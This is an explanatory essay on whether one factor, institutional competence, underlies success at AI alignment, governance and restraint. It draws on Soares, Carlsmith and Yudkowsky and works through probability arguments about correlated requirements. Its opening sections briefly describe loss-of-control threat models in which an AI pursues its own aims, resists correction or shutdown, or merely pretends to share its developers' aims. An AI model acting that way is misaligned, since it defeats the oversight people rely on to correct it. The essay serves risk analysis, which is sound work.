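# Civilizational adequacy as a common factor in meeting the requirements for safe AI

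## The claim that alignment, governance and restraint share one cause

Civilizational adequacy is the degree to which a society's institutions as a whole notice, decide on and carry out what a serious problem requires. A common view holds that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will end well only if researchers learn to build systems that do what people intend, governments manage the technology competently, and those who could build dangerous systems hold back until they can build them safely. Nate Soares, who at the time led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, argued in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) that a society able to meet one of these success conditions is probably able to meet the others, and he judged that ours falls well short.

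The report concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability at that work. The central worry is loss of control, in which a system pursues its own aims and people can no longer correct it or shut it down. Writers disagree widely about how likely this is. MIRI's *The Problem* is near the pessimistic end and calls human extinction the default outcome if governments do not halt development.

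### What each condition requires

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when it is very capable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, divides the building of trustworthy systems into specification (defining the system's purpose), design and implementation, and verification (checking that the system works as specified). Developers need all three because a system can faithfully follow a badly chosen goal, or appear sound in tests but behave differently in use. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* makes the pessimistic case that, without breakthroughs in alignment, an AGI skilled in science and engineering will not value human survival as an end and will want to kill all humans if it can. Nobody knows how hard alignment is. In *Paths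 and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) uses the term "problem profile" for the technical facts that determine the difficulty, which people can discover but not choose, such as which training methods produce systems that only pretend to share their developers' aims.

Governance covers the laws, standards, agencies and agreements through which societies steer the development and use of AI. It requires officials to understand a danger in time, choose rules that reduce it, and get companies and other states to comply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on guidance from over 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Developers also often keep key information to themselves,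 according to *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of the report by the digital-policy project CADE. The summary adds that many companies have published voluntary safety frameworks, but only a few jurisdictions have begun to write risk management into law.

Restraint means holding back from building or deploying AI systems that nobody can yet make safe. The case for it is that the pace of development may not leave enough time for alignment research. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes what one developer can do alone from what several must do together. A company ahead of its rivals can use its lead to work on safety, but that lead may be very short. A company can also drop out of the race, but the remaining companies will continue to create the same risk. National governments can bind the companies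 within their borders, which Carlsmith considers the more hopeful part, but no comparable authority exists between states.

He gives a numerical example of why restraint between states is hard but not hopeless. A country expects a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. The country has reason to rush if its rival will, but if the rival will wait, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, so waiting is probably better. This is a stag hunt, in which cooperation is stable as long as each side expects it from the other, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Cooperation still fails if one side believes the danger is unreal, because that side will rush regardless. Restraint therefore requires sound beliefs about risk on all sides, as well as good intentions.

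### Why some writers hold that all are needed

The conditions support one another. Restraint gives alignment researchers the time they need, and governance can provide the assurance about competitors that a cautious developer needs. A technical solution is of little use unless developers recognise it as one and apply it. Carlsmith captures much of this in a simple model that compares the most capable AI a developer has built with the most capable AI it can build safely. Disaster threatens when the first level exceeds the second. Safety research raises the safe level, risk evaluation shows where both levels lie, and restraint keeps developers from exceeding the safe level. He adds a background variable, "backdrop capacity", for how well a civilization functions in general, including the quality of its public discussion, its core institutions and its ability to resolve conflict. This variable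 influences all the others, sometimes only indirectly. His claim is weaker than Soares's because it leaves open how much of the variation in each condition backdrop capacity explains.

Other analyses treat the requirements as alternatives. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four layers of safety, any one of which would be enough for humanity to survive: technical barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, powerful systems turn out to have harmless goals, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* likewise treats breakthroughs in alignment and in global coordination as alternatives. Soares partly agrees, granting that a good enough technical solution might remove the need for good coordination. The requirement is therefore defensible only in a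 weaker form than the usual one. An overwhelming success in one area could make up for failures in the others, but if successes are only partial, which seems likelier, some of each is necessary. Competent people would still have to adopt even an excellent alignment method, and someone would have to enforce a ban.

A shared cause makes layers of protection more likely to succeed together, and more likely to fail together, than if they were independent. This raises the chance of safety when every layer must succeed and lowers it when one success is enough. Cappelen and colleagues therefore make survival depend on how reliable each layer is and on whether the layers fail independently.

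### Soares's argument of 2022

Soares wrote his post to clarify that he thought most possible outcomes were ruinous and that survival would take a long run of things going right. Some people had taken him to believe that humanity would have to be unlucky to end in ruin. He estimated a more than 90% chance that misaligned AGI would cause ruin within the lifetimes of people now living, not counting deliberate misuse.

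His list has three groups of requirements. The first concerns the state of the world. There must be a workable strategy for using early AGI to prevent catastrophe, and a leading organisation must accept it and have time to carry it out, which probably requires either that one organisation is years ahead or that all the capable ones are very cautious. Governments must also not blunder in ways that block the attempt. The second group concerns the technical work. Researchers must foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it, much of the time without an actual AGI to study. The third concerns the organisation that builds AGI. Its staff must tell real alignment solutions from false ones under intense pressure, notice signs of danger, and keep the technology from leaking. These groups do not match alignment, governance and restraint exactly. Restraint, for instance, appears in the first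 group as a source of time and in the second as an alternative to finishing the research without an AGI to study.

Soares acknowledges that a list like his can make any outcome look improbable if one multiplies the probabilities of the steps as though they were unrelated. He concedes that his steps are correlated, mainly because "the world is derpy" (clumsy and foolish), so solving one of the problems would be evidence of an ability to solve the others. He also accepts that, however many problems he adds, the chance of survival cannot fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

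The concession gives him little hope, because he thinks that competence is very low. He cites the American response to COVID-19 and the state of alignment research, most of which seems to him not to engage with the problems that could be lethal. The one variable he knows of that could overturn his whole argument is whether humanity will rapidly become "much more competent about AGI than it appears to be about everything else". He bases the remaining probability of survival on that possibility, on the chance that his model is wrong in some other way, and on a very small chance that humanity gets through at its present level of competence.

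Soares suspects that many people's optimism depends on civilizational adequacy without their noticing it. He writes that technical people know their own field is in disarray but imagine that policy people have things under control, while policy people imagine the same of the technical side. He offers this as an impression, without a survey. If he is right, neither group's optimistic forecasts about the other's work deserve much weight. A less gloomy explanation, which he does not pursue, is that people see their own field's failures up close and may overestimate them.

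His evidence for the link itself is thin. If a single weakness lay behind both, one would expect poor performance in a pandemic and in alignment research, but two chosen failures cannot establish a correlation. Establishing one would also require checking whether successes occur together.

### Three claims in one argument

Soares's argument runs together three claims that stand on different evidence.

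1. The success conditions are positively correlated, so that good news about one is good news about the others.
2. The correlation comes from one common factor, institutional competence: the ability of governments, companies and research fields to do what their tasks require.
3. That factor is at a low level.

Success at several tasks can be correlated without competence being the cause. Suppose a town lies on a river that sometimes floods over a week and sometimes overnight. In each flood, the town must strengthen its levee, evacuate the low streets, and keep residents from going home too early. All three tasks go well in a slow flood and badly in a fast one. Their success is correlated because it depends on how fast the river rises, and the town may be very well run.

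Now suppose that every flood is alike and one office handles all the work, with a high level of competence that never changes and that everyone knows exactly. Every result depends on that competence, but a success at the levee gives no new reason to expect a good evacuation, because everyone already knew how competent the office was. Strictly, claim 2 presupposes a correlation to explain. But its causal part, that one competence lies behind every outcome, can be true without a correlation.

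In another town the levee contractor is corrupt, the evacuation staff have no training, and the police lack vehicles. Competence is low everywhere, but for unrelated reasons, so fixing one office would do nothing for the others. Low competence in alignment, governance and restraint would likewise be enough to justify worry, but only a common factor would justify hoping that one kind of reform could improve all three.

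Humanity will develop advanced AI only once, so evidence on the correlation has to be indirect. One kind of evidence is whether countries, periods or fields that do well at one demanding task also do well at others. Another is whether work on one condition interferes with another. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes such a conflict between control and distribution. Some risks are reasons to restrict access to powerful models and to research, while the risk that a few people gain too much power is a reason to spread access and require openness. Carlsmith has a related concern that many versions of international restraint tend to concentrate power. Such conflicts would weaken a positive correlation even among competent institutions, although competent institutions might also manage them better.

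Showing that alignment, governance and restraint share one cause requires ruling out other explanations for any tendency to succeed or fail together. The most obvious alternative is technical difficulty. If alignment turns out to be easy, researchers will solve it, regulators will have less to do, and developers will rarely need to hold back, even if no one has become more competent. Slow progress in AI would also make all three easier. A widely shared belief that the danger is real could produce research funding, legislation and caution at once, even in a society that remained mediocre at everything else. Some causes also affect one condition far more than another. Carlsmith expects that AI systems could do much of the work of alignment research, but he regards restraint as an especially political problem, which depends on the interests and decisions of people and institutions and is harder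 to solve by adding automated labour. Alignment could then advance quickly without any improvement in restraint. Evidence that the same institutions perform similarly on very different kinds of tasks, or that reforms spread from one institution to others, would support the claim of a single factor.

Records of institutional performance are plentiful, but whether they show low competence depends on the task. Carlsmith accordingly defines a civilization's "competence profile" as the range of problem profiles on which it would avoid losing control of AI. The same institutions could be good enough for an easy version of the alignment problem and hopeless for a hard one, so an estimate like Soares's requires a view of the technical problem as well as of society. Competence can also change. Carlsmith cites the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about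 six trillion of today's dollars, according to figures he takes from a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares. This is strong evidence of what states can do once they accept that a threat is real, but weaker evidence that they would accept it in time when the threat is a technology that has not yet caused the feared harm.

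## What adequacy means and what makes institutions inadequate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, set out the idea of adequacy in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a book about when a person can reasonably expect to do better than established institutions. He extends the economists' notion of an efficient market to medicine, science and government. This lets him explain institutional failure through incentives, without assuming that anyone is foolish or wicked.

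### Efficiency, inexploitability and adequacy

A market price is efficient relative to an observer who cannot predict the average direction of its next move, though the price can still turn out to be badly wrong. Yudkowsky's example is Microsoft stock. An ordinary investor who thinks it is underpriced has to assume that many well-paid specialists with large computers have missed a chance to make money, even though any of them could have taken it and pushed the price up by buying.

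Inexploitability is a weaker property, because a price can be predictably wrong and still offer nobody a profit. Yudkowsky imagines a town with 10,000 houses for sale, 20,000 buyers who believe that prices can only rise, and 10,000 professional investors who expect a fall. If the houses were shares, the professionals could borrow some, sell them and buy them back later for less, which would bring the price down at once. Nobody can do this with a house, so the optimists bid against one another until half of them drop out, and the professionals can only stay away. Underpriced houses will still be scarce, because any investor can buy them.

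Adequacy extends this reasoning to goods other than money. A part of society is adequate, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000" if people have already taken the obvious opportunities to save that many lives for that sum. His own example is his wife's severe winter depression, which standard treatment with a small lightbox did not relieve but a stay in sunny Chile did. He searched for research on much brighter indoor light, found none, and hung about 130 LED bulbs in their home for roughly $600. Two winters later, the depression seemed mostly gone. One patient with no comparison group cannot establish that the treatment works. Yudkowsky was also unsure whether the research was missing. After leafing through a specialist volume, he would have bet only at close to even odds on whether anyone had tried the treatment.

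Inexploitability concerns a single resource, such as dollars, while adequacy concerns the rate at which a system turns one thing into another, such as dollars into years of healthy life. Medicine can therefore be poor at turning money and effort into cures even when so many able people compete for money and fame in the field that both are very hard to win.

### How a cheap way to save lives goes undone

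Yudkowsky shows how this can happen with a simplified model of academic research, in which every project needs one researcher and one funder. Researchers want citations, and someone in the field will take on any visible project that yields at least two per day of work, such as a 40-day project that yields 80. Funders at first care only about doing good, and will pay for anything that produces a year of healthy life for $100.

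Suppose an obvious project would produce 1,000 years of healthy life per dollar but hardly any citations. No ordinary researcher will take it on. But the gap is fragile, because one researcher willing to give up citations can get funding immediately and do the work. A second such researcher would move on to the next-best neglected project, perhaps one that yields 500 years per dollar, and each additional researcher would make the field more adequate.

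The outcome changes if funders want prestige, which Yudkowsky measures in "microHawkings", each a millionth of the prestige of a public association with the physicist Stephen Hawking. He assumes that some funder will accept any offer of at least 20 microHawkings per dollar, or one whole Hawking for $50,000. Projects that offer enough citations and prestige then get done, at least roughly. He concedes that this does not strictly follow, because academia matches researchers with funders much less well than a stock exchange matches buyers with sellers. A project that would produce 100 years of healthy life per dollar, but few citations and little prestige, remains undone. An altruistic researcher probably cannot find a funder for it, and an altruistic funder probably cannot find a qualified researcher. This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which each party is doing the best it can for itself,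 given what the others do.

An altruistic researcher and an altruistic funder could still find each other, but their chances depend on how rare they are and how many people have to agree. If one in a hundred researchers and one in a hundred funders put lives first, a random pairing would match two altruists once in 10,000 tries. If the project also needs a regulator's consent, and altruists are equally rare among regulators, the chance falls to one in a million. The real odds are better because people search for partners instead of pairing up at random, but the number of separate obstacles matters much more than the size of any one of them.

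Competition also protects a bad equilibrium against newcomers with better ideas. Someone with a better treatment still has to compete for grants, journal space and colleagues' attention with people who spend their whole careers pursuing them. Yudkowsky calls it the "Free Energy Fallacy" to believe that doing a system's official job better is enough to take it over.

### Why American hospitals kept using a harmful infant formula

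Two chapters of the book sort the causes of inadequacy into three groups. Their title refers to Moloch, a name Scott Alexander borrowed from an Allen Ginsberg poem for outcomes that everyone hates and nobody can end alone. The main example is infants who cannot digest food and must be fed through a vein. From 1961 the standard formula took its fat from soybean oil, which lacks a form of omega-3 fat that the body needs. Yudkowsky cites a small trial, as retold in a popular diet book, in which 42 infants who already had liver damage received fish oil and 49 received soybean oil. Four of the 42 died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 18 of the 49. In 2012 only one American hospital, in Boston, could supply a correct formula, and the law forbade selling it across state lines. By 2016 a doctor could apply for an emergency permit to use Omegaven, a fish-oil product, once a child's liver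 was damaged.

In the first group of causes, decision-makers gain little from deciding well. A large trial might have settled the question of the formula, but journals and universities reward scientists much more for making a discovery than for confirming one. Legislators could have changed the rules but would have gained nothing personally from doing so.

A second group involves knowledge that cannot reach the people who need it. Sellers of good and bad used cars all say that their cars are sound, so a buyer learns nothing from the assurance. Similarly, when a biochemist raises the alarm about infant formula, the public also hears hundreds of other alarms and cannot easily tell which are justified. Yudkowsky admits that it is a stretch to put cognitive biases in this group, but he includes them because someone who notices a bias in an official cannot prove to that official that the criticism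 deserves trust.

The remaining causes are bad equilibria, in which everyone would gain by changing together but anyone who changes alone loses. A doctor who used an unapproved formula would lose their job, and a hospital that kept the doctor on would face a lawsuit. A hospital that published its death rates before its rivals did would only frighten its patients. In *Scott Alexander on Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the economist Arnold Kling quotes Alexander's more familiar example of people who dislike Facebook but stay on it because their friends are there, while their friends stay for the same reason.

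*Moloch's Toolbox (2/2)* extends this to politics. When a seat goes to whoever gets the most votes, people avoid candidates they expect others to reject. Journalists treat unusual proposals as blunders, so politicians keep quiet about them, even if many voters would privately agree. Reforming the voting rules is itself such a proposal. Yudkowsky thinks these political problems are quite often behind failures in other sectors, because they prevent changes to the laws that block improvement.

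Explanations of this kind are easy to invent, and Yudkowsky warns against sloppy cynicism. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, he considers the simpler explanation that infants died because their parents did not really care. If so, few parents would have tried very hard to save them, but some drove for hours every month to fetch the fish-oil formula from Boston. This is evidence against the simpler explanation, but it does not confirm his more complicated one.

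Cases where performance improved after incentives changed are better evidence. Infections from tubes placed in large veins once killed about 60,000 American patients a year, although a five-item checklist could prevent at least half of these infections. Infections fell by 43% nationwide once hospitals began to adopt such precautions. The Affordable Care Act probably helped, since it had by then tied some federal payments to fewer infections. Yudkowsky also quotes an analysis by Hyman and Silver, according to which the death rate under anaesthesia stayed at over a hundred times its later level for more than two decades, despite extensive research on the problem. The rate fell after the profession rethought its methods and adopted standards that anaesthetists could be sued for breaching. Methods and incentives improved together in both cases, so neither case isolates the effect of incentives,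 but both show that a profession can improve enormously without recruiting cleverer people.

### From a failing sector to a failing civilization

For Yudkowsky, adequacy is relative to a particular sector, good and price. He thinks the short-term pricing of large companies' shares is what modern civilization does best. Firms pay very able people to find errors, results come back quickly, and anyone who finds an error gets rich by correcting it. Few other activities have all these features, so he advises readers to divide society into areas of higher and lower competence. His mixed experience of American medicine led him to conclude that he should check its competence case by case. Emergency staff stayed calm when he feared his then girlfriend had brain damage, and she turned out to have a migraine. But a dermatologist prescribed a cream that did nothing for his dandruff, which an imported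 antifungal shampoo later cleared up.

He nevertheless argues that "the inadequacy of the part implies the inadequacy of the whole". This follows from his definitions. If hospitals leave a cheap way of saving infants unused, then the society that contains those hospitals has left it unused too, since nobody from outside stepped in. The inference holds only for the same good at the same price. It gives no reason to expect that a society which fails at infant nutrition will also fail at regulating AI, and Soares's argument depends on this sort of step. The label also applies too easily. A society is inadequate in this sense whether it has overlooked one bargain or ten thousand, but a claim about civilizational adequacy has to be about degree.

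Yudkowsky goes further in the same chapter. Since nobody on Earth had fixed the infant formula, he concludes that everyone with the necessary understanding, concern and initiative must have had something more important to do, and that such people must therefore be extremely scarce. If he is right, this scarcity would be a common factor, because alignment research, AI regulation and many other causes would all depend on the same few people. But his own model suggests another explanation. Capable altruists may have seen how many obstacles there were to fixing the formula and chosen problems where one person could accomplish something. A problem that nobody has tackled may therefore indicate a shortage of such people, or only that none of them could have solved it alone.

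The more promising way to argue from the sector to the whole civilization is to identify shared causes. Yudkowsky traces many failures to the same political layer, and one of his characters argues that the governments of rich countries go wrong in similar ways because they face similar pressures and copy one another. Statistical measures of government quality can help test this claim. Yudkowsky's main case fits it poorly, since European regulators had approved Omegaven while American hospitals could not freely use it. He acknowledges this and replies that different political systems are bad in different ways. The reply is reasonable, but it describes several separate weaknesses, so a single shared weakness would explain less.

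### The Bank of Japan

The book opens with a much larger institution, Japan's central bank. From reading economics bloggers, above all Scott Sumner, Yudkowsky had come to believe that the bank was creating too little money and that this mistake was costing the country trillions of dollars. In his theory, such a mistake could last because a single committee controls the money supply and its members receive no bonus when the economy grows. Investors who recognise the mistake can price it into Japanese shares, but this does not correct the policy.

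In 2013 the Bank of Japan's new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, began a programme meant to double the money supply, under pressure from the newly elected prime minister, Shinzo Abe. Yudkowsky wrote that real GDP (output adjusted for inflation) had been declining but immediately grew by 2.3%. He took this as confirmation that an amateur who chose the right experts to trust could know better than the bank.

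Matthew Barnett checked the claim against official data in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023) and found that it did not match. Apart from the fall during the global recession, Japan's real GDP had not been declining before 2013. It grew by about 2.0% that year, but Barnett could see no significant change in the trend under Kuroda. The article that Yudkowsky cited for later developments dealt mainly with employment and contained no figures on real GDP. Inflation did not settle at the bank's 2% target, at least until 2022, and a brief jump in prices in April 2014 was almost certainly due to a rise in sales tax. Barnett objected that one of the book's two major examples of an outsider outdoing the experts did not support its argument. He did not conclude that looser policy was wrong, and he knew of no strong disagreement with Sumner.

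One reply to Barnett was that the policy Yudkowsky favoured was never really tried. If its purpose was to raise inflation and inflation hardly rose, then the prediction about growth remains untested, and Yudkowsky's error was to count it as a success. Barnett partly agreed. The Japanese economy grew by about 2% a year in nominal terms and 1% in real terms between 2013 and 2017, which made him sympathetic to the view that the bank had not done enough. But he maintained that if tight money had been costing trillions, even a partial change in policy should have had large, visible effects.

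After Barnett's correction, the example is no longer evidence that Yudkowsky's method works, and the reply does not change that. The incentive argument can still explain how a central bank could persist in error, but the explanation is incomplete. The lack of a bonus explains why the governors might fail to correct a mistake, but not why they would keep money too tight instead of too loose. A sincere belief in tight money would explain that choice, but such a belief is much closer to misjudgement than to bad incentives. The bank was also under outside pressure, since Nobel laureates had criticised its policy, earlier governments had pressed it to create more money, and an election finally changed its leadership.

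Reviewers were more interested in what the book says about individual judgement. In *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson praised its insight into how bureaucracies fail and said its central question was when people are justified in acting as if they know better than the leading experts. A *Book review* (2017) on the blog Bayesian Investor said Yudkowsky had found a middle course between too much respect for prestigious institutions and the cynicism of most outsiders, but added that people who claim to see such problems ought to have decent evidence of their own ability. Alexander, in his *Book Review* (2017), compared the work to theodicy, the branch of theology that asks how a good God can permit evil, with the invisible hand of the market in God's place. Yudkowsky needs to show only that some institutions fail badly to justify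 an individual's occasional distrust of experts. But estimating how a civilization will handle AI requires knowing how well its institutions usually perform, and striking failures are a poor sample for judging that.

### Carlsmith's vocabulary

Carlsmith asks more directly what a whole civilization would have to be good at. His simple model has three such abilities, which he calls "security factors": safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint. He compares them to what explorers need in a dark cave with patches of toxic slime: a lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, a flashlight to find it, and the patience to clear the way before walking on.

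Alignment research corresponds to safety progress, and restraint is a separate factor. Governance contributes to all three factors, since a government can fund research, require tests and forbid dangerous projects. Backdrop capacity supports all three, and includes economic growth, health, education, and virtues such as prudence and integrity, as well as good institutions and public debate. Some of these can also work against safety. A rich society with excellent scientists and efficient companies will produce better safety research, but it will also build powerful AI sooner. Whether more backdrop capacity makes AI safer therefore depends on which part of it increases.

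He relates competence to the technical problem profile with a simple formula:

chance of avoiding failure = sum over all problem profiles of (chance of facing that profile × chance of avoiding failure on it)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the problem has a 50% chance of being easy, a 30% chance of being moderate and a 20% chance of being hard, and that a civilization would avoid failure in 90%, 50% and 5% of those cases respectively. Its overall chance of success is 45% + 15% + 1%, or 61%. Two people who agree about its institutions may still disagree about its chances, because someone sure that the problem is easy would put them at 90% and someone sure that it is hard would put them at 5%. Carlsmith concludes that the aim should be to raise competence where this adds most to the overall chance of success, instead of insisting on safety in the worst case. In the example, raising the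 chance of success on moderate problems from 50% to 70% adds six percentage points to the total, while a 20-point improvement on hard problems adds four. He still finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, and thinks it worthwhile to improve the odds in that case too.

Success can also take two forms, both of which avoid loss of control. In "victory", people gain the main benefits of superintelligence, while in "costly non-failure" they give up some of those benefits. A civilization that is weak at alignment research could still achieve costly non-failure through restraint.

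Carlsmith's framework is better than Yudkowsky's for judging civilization as a whole, because it treats competence as a matter of degree and ties it to a particular task. But it does not explain why competence is high in one place and low in another, which requires going back to incentives.

### What incentives predict about AI

If Yudkowsky's incentive account is right, many of the people closest to AI would notice its dangers but say little, whereas if the problem were simply stupidity, they would fail to notice them. Yudkowsky reported in 2017 that he commonly heard from AI researchers who worried about AGI safety but did not dare to say so openly. This is one man's impression, based on people who chose to confide in him, but it fits his account.

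Public opinion on the subject should also move in jumps. When people keep quiet because they expect others to disapprove, support can grow unseen for years and then appear suddenly. This is how Yudkowsky explains the rapid acceptance of same-sex marriage in American politics. He believes something similar happened with AGI in 2014, when Elon Musk spoke offhandedly of "summoning the demon" and found that the remark did not harm his reputation. A careful essay by Stephen Hawking had not had that effect. Yudkowsky thinks readers took its sober tone as a sign that people had to watch their words on the topic. He offers no data for either story, and a slow change in private opinion could produce much the same public record.

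Incentives should make a single organisation good at some things and bad at others. If a company's customers and investors reward more capable models, the same engineers can be brilliant at building them and careless about testing them, whereas engineers who lacked ability would do both badly. Replacing the company's leaders with wiser people would therefore achieve little as long as the pressures on them stayed the same, but a law that made unsafe products expensive could change how the existing staff behave. If careless testing continued after safety had become profitable, that would be evidence against the incentive explanation and for either poor judgement or technical difficulty.

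A few committed people should also be able to do more for alignment research than for restraint. Where only one part of a system is at fault, one altruist in the right place can make up for it. MIRI, as Yudkowsky describes it, relied on individual donors so that its researchers could pursue long projects without competing for journal publications. An unfashionable line of alignment research can go ahead if a donor and a qualified researcher both want it. Restraint needs rival companies, their investors and several governments to act more or less together, and any one of them that acts alone puts itself at a disadvantage. Other things being equal, neglected alignment work should therefore find support well before restraint does. If both suffered only from a general lack of intelligence, there would be no reason to expect that order.

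## How a shared cause changes the odds of success

A shared cause makes conditions succeed or fail together, so multiplying their separate chances of success understates the chance of meeting them all. When any one of several safeguards would be enough, multiplying their separate chances of failure overstates the protection they provide. Some published estimates of AI risk multiply chances in this way.

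### Estimates built from many steps

In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, recounts that Silver listed six stages, from an early free-for-all to a possible fight at the party convention, and gave Trump at best an even chance of passing each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 75%.

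Low odds in August may have been reasonable, since the nomination surprised many people. The likelier mistake was about the later stages. A candidate who has won four times against expectation is probably stronger than he looked, and his chances in the fifth stage should reflect that. Multiplication is exact as long as each step takes the earlier ones as given:

chance of A, B and C = chance of A × chance of B given A × chance of C given A and B

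The multiple-stage fallacy is to list many stages, give each a moderate probability, and multiply these into a small number without making this adjustment. Even people who know the rule adjust too little, according to Arbital, because imagining four victories changes their minds much less than seeing them would. They also overlook routes that skip a stage. Trump collected enough delegates to avoid a convention fight, so he never had to pass Silver's sixth stage. And because people tend to avoid extreme probabilities, a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages. Warnings against overconfidence make people even more reluctant to give high probabilities. The market's 75% corresponded to something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance at the convention, and 90% would have sounded rash without a market to support it.

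Soares suspected Carlsmith of the same error. In a 2021 report, Carlsmith had estimated a risk of about 5% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, using an argument with six premises and a shorter version with three. Soares replied in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. His own figures for the three-step version were 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% overall.

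Carlsmith answered that some claims do require several unrelated things to happen, such as winning the lottery and, shortly afterward, being struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Multiplying the probabilities is right for those claims. Where an underlying factor links the steps, he would make that factor a separate premise, and one of the candidates he named was general civilizational incompetence.

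The error also has a reverse form. Someone who lists six routes to an outcome and gives each an even chance if the others fail will conclude that the outcome is 98% likely. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes a version in which a person slightly overestimates the chances of several mutually exclusive routes, then adds them up. According to the post, people seldom do this sum explicitly. They say that the case for something is disjunctive, meaning that it could happen in many ways, and leave others to imagine the total.

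Pessimists can therefore make survival look improbable by listing what it requires, just as optimists can make catastrophe look improbable. Soares illustrated this with figures that were not his own. If survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), its chance is only 22.5%. Carlsmith objected that this estimate depends on whether humanity needs all three. For example, a mediocre research community might still solve an easy version of the problem, and people might survive even if AGI arrived in less than 20 years. The objection is sound and applies to any list of requirements, however carefully its author has chosen the probabilities.

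### What the separate chances leave open

Suppose that a good outcome requires five conditions, each with a 50% chance of being met. If they are independent, the chance of meeting all five is about 3.1%, or 1 in 32. Without independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to 50%. It would be zero if meeting some of the conditions always prevented another, and it cannot exceed 50% because all five cannot be met more often than any one of them is.

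For conditions with separate chances p₁ to pₙ, the general limits are:

highest chance that all hold = the smallest of the separate chances

lowest chance that all hold = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1), or zero if this is negative

Mathematicians call these the Fréchet bounds. The lower bound assumes that failures never overlap. If five conditions each fail 10% of the time, and never together, all five hold 50% of the time. The upper bound assumes that the failures always coincide, in which case all five hold 90% of the time. If the failures are independent, all five hold about 59% of the time.

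Independence is thus an assumption about how the conditions are related, and not the most cautious one. A strong enough conflict between conditions, such as the one between restricting access to powerful models and keeping power widely spread, could lower the chance of meeting all five to below 3.1%.

### Competent and incompetent worlds

Carlsmith's advice to turn the shared factor into a premise is easy to follow with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 40% chance that we live in a competent world, where each of the five conditions has a 95% chance, and a 60% chance that we live in an incompetent one, where each has a 20% chance. Within either world the conditions are independent. Each condition still has an overall chance of 50%, because 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.5. But the chance that all five hold is now

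0.4 × 0.95⁵ + 0.6 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.31

or 31%, ten times the figure for independent conditions. Almost all of it comes from the competent world.

The increase arises because each success makes it more likely that we are in the competent world. The first condition has a 50% chance of holding. If it holds, the chance that we are in the competent world rises from 40% to 76%, and the second condition has a 77% chance. If each condition continues to hold, the third has a 90% chance, the fourth 94% and the fifth 95%. Multiplying these five figures gives 31% again. A forecaster who wrote 50% beside every condition would be right about each one taken alone but would greatly underestimate the chance that all five hold. If the first condition fails, the chance of a competent world falls to 4%, and the next condition has only a 23% chance.

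The correlation would disappear if we knew which world we were in, as with the flood office whose competence everyone knew. The chance of meeting all five conditions would be 77% in the competent world and about 0.03% in the incompetent one. Two forecasts can also be correlated when the events have little to do with each other. Carlsmith thought that the ease of alignment, a rival candidate for the common factor, was largely unrelated to the quality of civilization's response, but he accepted that someone's beliefs about the two could be linked through a more general question, such as whether Yudkowsky is usually right about these matters. Such a link is a reason to revise several estimates together, but it does not mean that reforming institutions would make alignment easier.

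The figure of 31% also depends on how different the two worlds are. Suppose each condition has a 70% chance in the competent world and about 37% in the incompetent one. The overall chance of each is still 50%, but all five now hold only about 7% of the time, and one success raises the chance of the next to 55% instead of 77%. A weak common factor therefore still leaves a long list of requirements unlikely to be met. It is more useful to measure how well success at one task predicts success at another than to establish only that the correlation is positive.

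Even with a strong common factor, success is unlikely if competence is unlikely. Suppose the chance of a competent world is 5%, and each of the five conditions still has a 95% chance of holding in a competent world and a 20% chance in an incompetent one. All five then hold about 3.9% of the time, whereas treating them as independent would give less than 0.1%. The correlation makes success about fifty times as likely, but the chance is still low. Soares can therefore accept that his requirements are correlated and remain more than 90% confident of ruin.

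### Whether a longer list can lower the odds

Soares claims that listing more problems cannot push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. In the two-world example, that minimum would be 40%, but the chance of success is already lower with five conditions. It falls to 24% with ten, 14% with twenty, and about 3% with fifty, because even a competent world with a 95% chance of meeting each condition will rarely meet all fifty. The claim holds only if competence makes meeting every condition nearly certain. To keep the chance of success above 36% with fifty conditions, the competent world would need about a 99.8% chance of meeting each one.

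Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, used a similar calculation to criticize multi-stage reasoning. Suppose someone estimates humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence separately for each year of a century. Knowing nothing in particular about 2093, they might think 99% a sensible figure for that year. Using 99% for every year implies a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone within the century. Harms was warning against picking a default number for a stage far into an imagined future. By 2093, people who had lived alongside superintelligence since 2026 would presumably have learned a lot about doing so safely, and the estimate for that year should account for this.

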